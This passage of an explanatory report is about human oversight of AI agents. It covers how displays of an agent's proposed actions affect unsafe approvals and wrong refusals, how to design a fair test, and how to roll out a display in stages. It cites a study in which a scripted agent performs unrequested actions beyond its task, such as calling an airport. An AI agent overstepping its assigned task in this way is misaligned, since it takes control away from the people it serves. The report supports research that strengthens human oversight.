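| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 10 of 120 |
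| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of events | 39 of 120 | 15 of 120 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 29 of 120 | 17 of 120 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence as well may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The stated consequences were certain, so the experiment supports defining the event clearly but doesn't test the effect of showing probabilities.

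### A test with known best answers

Researchers could test the hospital's display by asking people to judge many plans, some deliberately bad. They would first have to decide what counts as a mistake, which can be difficult. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. But 30 of the 34 people in this group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the call as overreach, but some of the people who approved it may have wanted the agent to make it.

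*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out what an experiment needs before researchers can call a decision flawed. Participants must know the possible outcomes, the actions they can take and how the researchers will score each combination of action and outcome. They also need enough information to work out the probability of each outcome. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard.

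For the hospital test, participants would need to know the $10,000 and $250,000 figures and how common risky plans are. Suppose half the plans in the test have a 10% chance of losing bookings and half have a 1% chance. A plan that loses bookings in 3 of 50 runs is then probably one of the risky ones, and its overall chance of losing bookings is about 9.3%. If only one plan in 50 is risky, the same result implies a chance of about 2.7%, and the safeguard isn't worth its cost. The display is identical in both cases, so participants who don't know the mix can't tell whether the safeguard is worthwhile.

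The researchers should score each choice against the best decision available at the time, not against the outcome. A participant who skips a worthwhile safeguard has made a mistake even if no bookings disappear. In the wildfire experiments, Fygenson and colleagues explained the payments, checked that participants understood them, and withheld the result of each decision so that people wouldn't learn from chance outcomes.

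Asking participants for the probability before they choose would also help. Someone who answers "1%" has misread the display, while someone who answers "6%" and still skips the safeguard has trouble with the decision. Hullman and colleagues distinguish these two errors from starting with the wrong background expectations and from failing to combine those expectations properly with new evidence. A clearer chart could fix a misreading but might not help someone who thinks 6% is negligible.

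The bad plans should fail in different ways. Some could have accurate forecasts that clearly show the safeguard is needed. In others, the agent's count could be wrong, with the evidence available to anyone who opens the details. A third group could cause harm through something the display lists as left out, such as the laboratory program. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries, because a confident error could mislead people. Their volunteers saw only correct statements, but in the researchers' tests, the software meant to find such violations flagged 107 of 120.

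### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Researchers have to count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, because a display could prevent every wrong approval by frightening people into refusing everything. They also have to consider how rare bad plans are outside the laboratory. In Hossain's experiment, half the requests were unsafe, and stating the consequence led to ten fewer wrong approvals and two more wrong refusals than showing the log. Suppose instead that 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people make errors at the same rates. The statement would then prevent fewer than two wrong approvals and cause about 16 extra wrong refusals. It would be worth using only if a wrong approval did about ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

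That could easily be true at a hospital, but the error rates might not stay the same. People who rarely see a bad plan may stop looking for one, so researchers should vary how often bad plans appear. This makes the test much larger. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between Hossain's last two displays, people would need to judge roughly 450 bad plans with each display, even if every judgement were independent. If one plan in 50 were bad, they would need to make more than 22,000 judgements per display.

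The test should compare the new display with a plain list of the plan's steps, which is closer to what overseers see now. If the new display does better, the reason could be the added facts or their arrangement, so a third group should see the list followed by the same facts in ordinary text. Researchers should also record how confident people are when they approve a bad plan, because the redesigned interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

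### Releasing the display in stages

A display that does well in a test can still cause trouble in daily use. The National Weather Service's trial of a hurricane cone with inland warnings is a useful model for introducing one gradually. According to its *Public Information Statement 24-42* (2024), the trial would begin around 15 August 2024, and the public could comment until 30 November. The existing cone stayed online unchanged, so nobody had to rely on the new one.

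The agency ran a second trial the following year. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2025 Hurricane Season* (2025), the agency responded to comments from the first year by adding to the legend the striped pattern for places under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. The new cone was due to replace the old one around 15 May 2026. Because compiling the inland warnings can take extra time, the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026) allows forecasters to publish a cone with only the coastal warnings first and replace it when the full version is ready.

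The evidence for adopting the new cone was the weak point. The agency cited strong support from users and recommendations from social science research. The Florida State survey showed that the new cone helped people find watches but not warnings, which favourable comments alone might never have revealed.

A hospital could copy the stages but require stronger evidence before moving from one to the next. For the first few months, the agent would save its forecasts without showing them to overseers, and staff would score them against what happened. Overseers would then see the new display beside the usual list of steps, but only for plans that staff could easily undo. The hospital would extend the display to riskier plans if it reduced wrong approvals without causing too many wrong refusals.

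The hospital would also need a fallback for when the simulations weren't ready. The overseer could see the list of steps with a notice that the forecast is missing, so that nobody assumes that no losses are predicted.
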